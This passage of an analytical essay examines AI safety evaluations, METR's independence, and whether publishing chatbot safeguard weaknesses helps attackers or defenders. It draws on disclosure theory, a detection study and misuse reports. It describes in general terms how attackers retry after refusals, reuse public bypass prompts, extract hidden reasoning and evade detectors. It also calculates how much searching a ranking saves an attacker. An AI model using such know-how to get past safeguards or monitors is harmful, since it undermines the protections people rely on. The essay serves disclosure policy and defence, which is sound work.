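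The evidence on METR's financial independence is more mixed. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. SE Gyges objects that $10 million of recent funding came through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving pays for, and that Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. This indirect link doesn't show that anyone influenced METR's findings.

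METR's published work gives some reason to trust METR as a reviewer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". One problem was a staff survey, which had a small sample and asked questions that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but they report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

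These cases show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. But readers can't tell from them how often an evaluator has softened a finding or avoided a question, because they see only what the evaluator chose to write.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. These rules would help with conflicts of interest over money and careers, but a company could still end an audit it had agreed to voluntarily, unless a law or binding contract prevented it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

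### Which claims each kind of access can support

A tester can combine the kinds of access in this table, and METR's team at Anthropic has some of each. The last column assumes that the company hands over complete records, and an auditor would also have to check that they are complete.

| Claim | Ordinary account | Model internals and further training | Company records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
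| A fault exists | Yes, if others can reproduce one failure | Yes, including faults that questions rarely trigger | Sometimes, from incident reports and internal tests |
| How common it is | Only for the tester's own prompts | More precisely, but still only for the chosen prompts | Yes, from logs of real use |
| Why it occurs | Rarely, though changing one detail at a time gives clues | Often, by tracing or altering the model's internal activity | Often, if the cause lies in training data, hidden instructions or filters |
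| Whether a dangerous ability is hidden | A lucky question can reveal one, but a clean result can't rule it out | The strongest evidence available, though not proof that nothing is hidden | Partly, from the company's own tests |
| Whether the company follows its own rules | Only where a breach shows in the product | Only for rules about the model itself | Yes, for most rules |

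## Whether publishing weaknesses helps attackers or defenders more

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment to keep its research from other developers, while GAO withheld its techniques because attackers might copy them. A published safety profile can show which model, topic or kind of user has the least protection. Companies can use this information to decide what to fix, and customers can use it to decide what to buy, but attackers can use it to narrow their search for weaknesses.

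### How much searching an attacker saves

Suppose four chatbots comply with some kind of dangerous request on 5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of tries. An attacker who has seen these figures uses the weakest chatbot and succeeds after 20 tries on average. One who picks a chatbot at random and stays with it needs 330, but one who tries the four in turn needs only about 60. Trying four chatbots in turn never takes more than four times as many tries, on average, as using only the weakest, so a ranking of four can save an attacker who would otherwise take turns at most three-quarters of the tries.

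A profile helps attackers most when it covers something they can easily change, such as which chatbot or kind of account they use. Someone who wants help with a bomb gains little from learning that a chatbot has weak safeguards on drugs. A comparison of several models on one dangerous subject is therefore more useful to an attacker than a list of one model's weak subjects.

How much a finding gives away also depends on its form.

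| Published finding | What an attacker gains | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| A rate, such as "1% of these attempts succeed" | An estimate of how many tries to expect | A way to track progress and decide how worried to be |
| A ranking of models | A choice of target | A way for customers to choose a safer product |
| A class of weakness, such as "unusual inputs can release memorised text" | A smaller area to search | A warning that every developer can check against its own models |
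| A working example | An attack that is ready to use | Proof that the flaw exists, and a test to run after a fix |

A working example saves the most effort because it replaces the whole search, and people can use it without understanding it. But it can stop working quickly on a hosted service. GAO's investigators first tried prompts from public bodies and academic studies, and all the prompts failed. A description of a class of weakness takes more skill to use but can stay useful for longer. After OpenAI blocked the original training-data exploit, Dropbox's engineers got a variant past the filter.

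Rates and rankings help defenders even when nobody has a fix, since a school or a bank can choose another product. They tell an attacker little more than a few dozen tries would. The case for publishing them is strong for most subjects.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour openness often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in its keys and designers should treat everything else as public.

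The rule works because a key is small and easy to replace. An attacker who knows every detail of a good cipher with a 128-bit key still faces about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible keys. If a key leaks, its owner picks another, and new messages are as safe as before. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to change.

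Some of this applies to AI services. Anyone with an account can probe a chatbot, so a company should expect attackers to learn a lot about its safeguards whether or not testers publish anything. Some safeguards also meet Kerckhoffs's standard fairly well. An AI agent that has no access to a customer's passwords can't leak them, even if an attacker knows exactly how the agent works.

Unlike ciphers, refusal training and filters have no key that a company can replace after a leak. Their weak points come from what the model learned, so the company has to retrain the model or add another filter, and either step can leave a related weakness in place or block harmless requests. Knowing the design also helps an attacker much more than it would with a good cipher. Someone with a copy of a filter can look for inputs it misses without sending the company any suspicious requests. Anthropic relied on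 a similar argument when it hid Fable 5's limits on AI research.

Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply here, as a recent detector shows. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of an attack, and treats the program's design as public in accordance with the principle. The program detected 81.1% of attacks of kinds it hadn't trained on and wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless inputs. But the researchers assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against someone who had read the paper, which is the case the principle is about. Even at the measured rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

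Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for companies not to rely on secrecy. But publishing a weakness can still do harm, because AI safeguards fall well short of the standard that makes openness safe for ciphers.

### When publication favours defence

The most useful analysis of this problem came out of an argument about GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding back the original wouldn't stop an attacker. Another team released Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because they thought defenders needed to study such a model.

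In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both OpenAI and its critics were borrowing ideas from software security, and asked when those ideas apply in other fields. They answered that it depends mainly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can use it, and whether a fix exists and spreads.

Publishing a flaw helps attackers little if they would soon have found it themselves or heard about it from one another. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this only by the most capable attackers, since a government agency might rediscover almost any flaw but most criminals could not. They also reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could make it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

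The attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what is published. A working example lets people with little skill use the finding, while a new insight mostly helps experts who had narrowly missed it.

Defenders may also already know what a tester is about to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies have many researchers, who are often the most likely to find a problem first. Still, outsiders have told AI companies about flaws the companies hadn't fixed, as the training-data leak showed. Publication can also lead more people to work on a solution, including those at other companies with the same flaw.

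Publishing a software flaw is often worthwhile because the flaw can be fixed. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the building's master-key system, which owners all over the world would have had to do by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

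Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They were thinking mostly of AI used against people, for example to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits a trust in familiar voices that no company can remove with a software patch.

Whether publishing a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards helps attackers or defenders more depends on how people get the model. A fix to a hosted chatbot reaches every user at once, though it may block only one way around the safeguards. Existing copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw, so publishing a new bypass helps defenders less. It may also help skilled attackers less than it seems to, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards anyway.

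The analysis hardly fits the teenage-account tests, because a teenager who gets dangerous dieting advice is usually the person harmed, and no outside attacker needs to be involved. Telling parents about the fault gives attackers almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately leave out benefits other than security, such as holding a company to account, which make up much of the value of a test like *Fake Friend*.

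Software's advantage has also shrunk since 2020. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports Google's warning that attackers now use AI to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each one fixed, and build an attack on it. Anyone who installs the update late is exposed. Hosted chatbots avoid most of this problem because nobody is left running the old version, but attackers can compare an open-weight model's new weights with the old ones while many people are still using the old version.

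### How long to wait

A simple model shows what a delay before publication can achieve. Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a flaw on their own. The chance that they find it during a 90-day wait is

1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%

The result changes a great deal for flaws that are harder to find.

| Attackers' daily chance of finding the flaw | Chance they find it within 90 days | Average time until they find it |
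|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2.7 years |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 27 years |

The 60% is more a reason for the company to fix the flaw sooner than for the tester to publish sooner. If the fix takes the full 90 days, attackers in the 1% case will know about the flaw for an average of 31 of those days. If the tester publishes on the first day, attackers can know about it from then until it is fixed. Immediate publication therefore reduces the danger only if the publicity gets the flaw fixed within 31 days instead of 90.

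Some companies act quickly without publicity. OpenAI blocked the Dropbox variant five days after hearing about it. With a fix that fast, attackers in the 1% case would have about four hours on average to use the flaw after a private report, compared with five days after immediate publication. This is a good argument for telling the company first, as testers normally do under coordinated disclosure. The deadline still matters, because a company has less reason to hurry without one.

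When no fix is possible, waiting to publish only postpones the harm. In the 1% case, there is a 40% chance that attackers still don't know about the flaw after 90 days. If they don't, publishing it then reveals it to them about 100 days early on average, which is a modest harm. In the 0.01% case, publishing reveals a flaw that attackers would probably not have found for decades, with no fix to offset the harm, so publishing a working example is very hard to justify.

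A general warning may still be worthwhile. A hospital that learns that a model can't reliably keep data private can stop giving it patients' records, even though nobody can repair the model. The hospital only needs to know the class of weakness to do this, without seeing the prompt that exploits it.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the daily chance for AI flaws. It probably varies widely. Several people stumbled on ChatGPT's training-data leak within a few months of one another in 2023, so at least some flaws are easy to find. The model also assumes that attackers share every flaw they find. One gang may keep a flaw secret, while publication reveals it to every attacker, so the model understates the harm of publishing.

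### What attackers are known to do

Developers' reports on misuse show that attackers probe safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes state-linked groups that kept trying after Google's chatbot Gemini declined to help. One group got useful answers on a later attempt, appeared to learn from this, and used the same approach for other tasks. Google then closed the accounts and strengthened its filters and the model. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found that such attempts had continued. It also found automated systems for opening new accounts to get around usage limits.

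The largest campaign had a different aim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in July 2026, to make its models reveal the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Such reasoning can help a rival copy a model's abilities. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google (2026) likewise reported in February that it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models, but no direct attacks on leading models by state-linked hacking groups. (Google's wording seems to leave out attempts to talk a model into helping, which it had reported three months earlier.)

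Many attackers don't need to get past a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In the hacking cases it describes, the models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and the attackers generally asked for things that looked innocent. A request to translate a message or fix some code can serve a scam or an ordinary business. A published refusal rate for openly harmful requests would have been of very little use to these attackers.

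It is also unclear how much attackers care about rankings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the politician who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described colleagues running Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. Attackers who are refused may therefore switch to less protected models, which they hardly need a published ranking to find.

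By contrast, *OpenAI's PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US (2026)* describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology policy. They had to get around OpenAI's block on users in China, although Chinese models were available. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. Quality, habit or convenience may matter to some attackers as much as weak safeguards do.

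The closest evidence that attackers reuse published bypasses comes from a Google report of January 2025. Computer Weekly writes that Google saw a "handful" of low-effort attempts to use publicly known bypass prompts on Gemini. Gemini gave one group some simple conversion code but refused to provide the same code in another programming language. According to Fortune (2025), a group also tried public prompts to get code for flooding websites with traffic, and Google said its safeguards restricted such content. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that attackers from more than 20 countries misused Gemini without finding new techniques. None of these accounts identifies who wrote the public prompts, which could have come from a research paper or an internet forum.

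Attackers also learn from other public material. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a scam network that removed long dashes from its writing, either by hand or by asking ChatGPT to do it, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI text. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers experimenting with giving an AI model a public collection of more than 85,000 old software flaws to make the model better at finding new ones. People had reported those flaws to a Chinese bug-bounty platform so that companies could fix them. This is a clear example of defensive knowledge becoming useful for attack, though it concerns ordinary software and not AI safeguards.

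Investigators do not seem to have publicly traced any misuse of an AI model to a published safety evaluation or a research paper about a model's weaknesses. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Companies can see what an attacker types but rarely what the attacker has read. They may never notice the most successful attackers, and they can't see people who run open-weight models on their own machines. They also choose which cases to publish.

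AI companies could produce much better evidence from their own records. When a researcher publishes a working bypass, the company could count how many accounts sent that prompt, or a close variant, in the month before and the month after. It could then check how many of those accounts belong to people trying to do harm, since curious users and other researchers will copy the prompt too. Even a few such counts would be better evidence than the analogies both sides now mostly rely on.

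### The precautions testers take

The simplest precaution is to withhold the prompts, as CAISI does with its hijacking, cyber-safeguard and biology questions. This prevents direct copying, but readers can't then judge whether the questions were fair. A tester can reduce the problem by publishing a hash of the prompts, a short code calculated from their text. An outside reviewer who later sees the prompts can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed them. Guo and colleagues similarly use hashes to link each attack to the model's reply and its grade. Someone independent still has to read the prompts to judge whether they were fair, because a hash can't show that.

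Testers can also publish only averages. An average failure rate of 5% across ten subjects could mean 5% on each, or 50% on one and none on the others. Neither an attacker nor a customer who cares about one of those subjects can tell which. But an average can reveal more than the tester intended. If a later report gives a rate of 0% for nine of the subjects, anyone can work out that the tenth must be 50%. Publishing only averages makes sense for weapons, where a detailed breakdown could guide an attacker. For homework help or advice on dieting, it mostly hides useful information from parents.

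Delaying publication of a weakness helps only if people use the time well. Ninety days is usually enough to block a known exploit in a hosted service, but for an open-weight model the same delay can help only the next release. A delay can also end early if somebody else makes the same discovery, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

Some researchers publish a defence along with the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend extra work on defensive tools for this reason, but point out that attackers can use those tools too. Grover's developers built a detector for the fake articles it generates. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of these new examples. An attacker with the detector could do the same filtering before posting anything, so making it freely available may help attackers.

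Sharing sensitive material only with vetted researchers keeps more of its value for defence. For a time, Grover's team published the model's code but made other researchers email them for the larger version of the model. Datasets of dangerous questions are obvious candidates for restricted sharing. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, started with 4,800 generated questions and kept 50 on biology that well-protected models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. The resulting set is good for measuring whether a strong model gives attackers extra help, but it is also a list of harmful questions that attackers can't easily answer with weaker models.

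Sharing material only with vetted groups becomes less secure as the number of groups grows. If each of ten groups has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50 groups, it is about 39%. One compromise is to give each group a different part of the dataset, so that a leak exposes less and can be traced to its source. However, the groups then can't compare their results directly.
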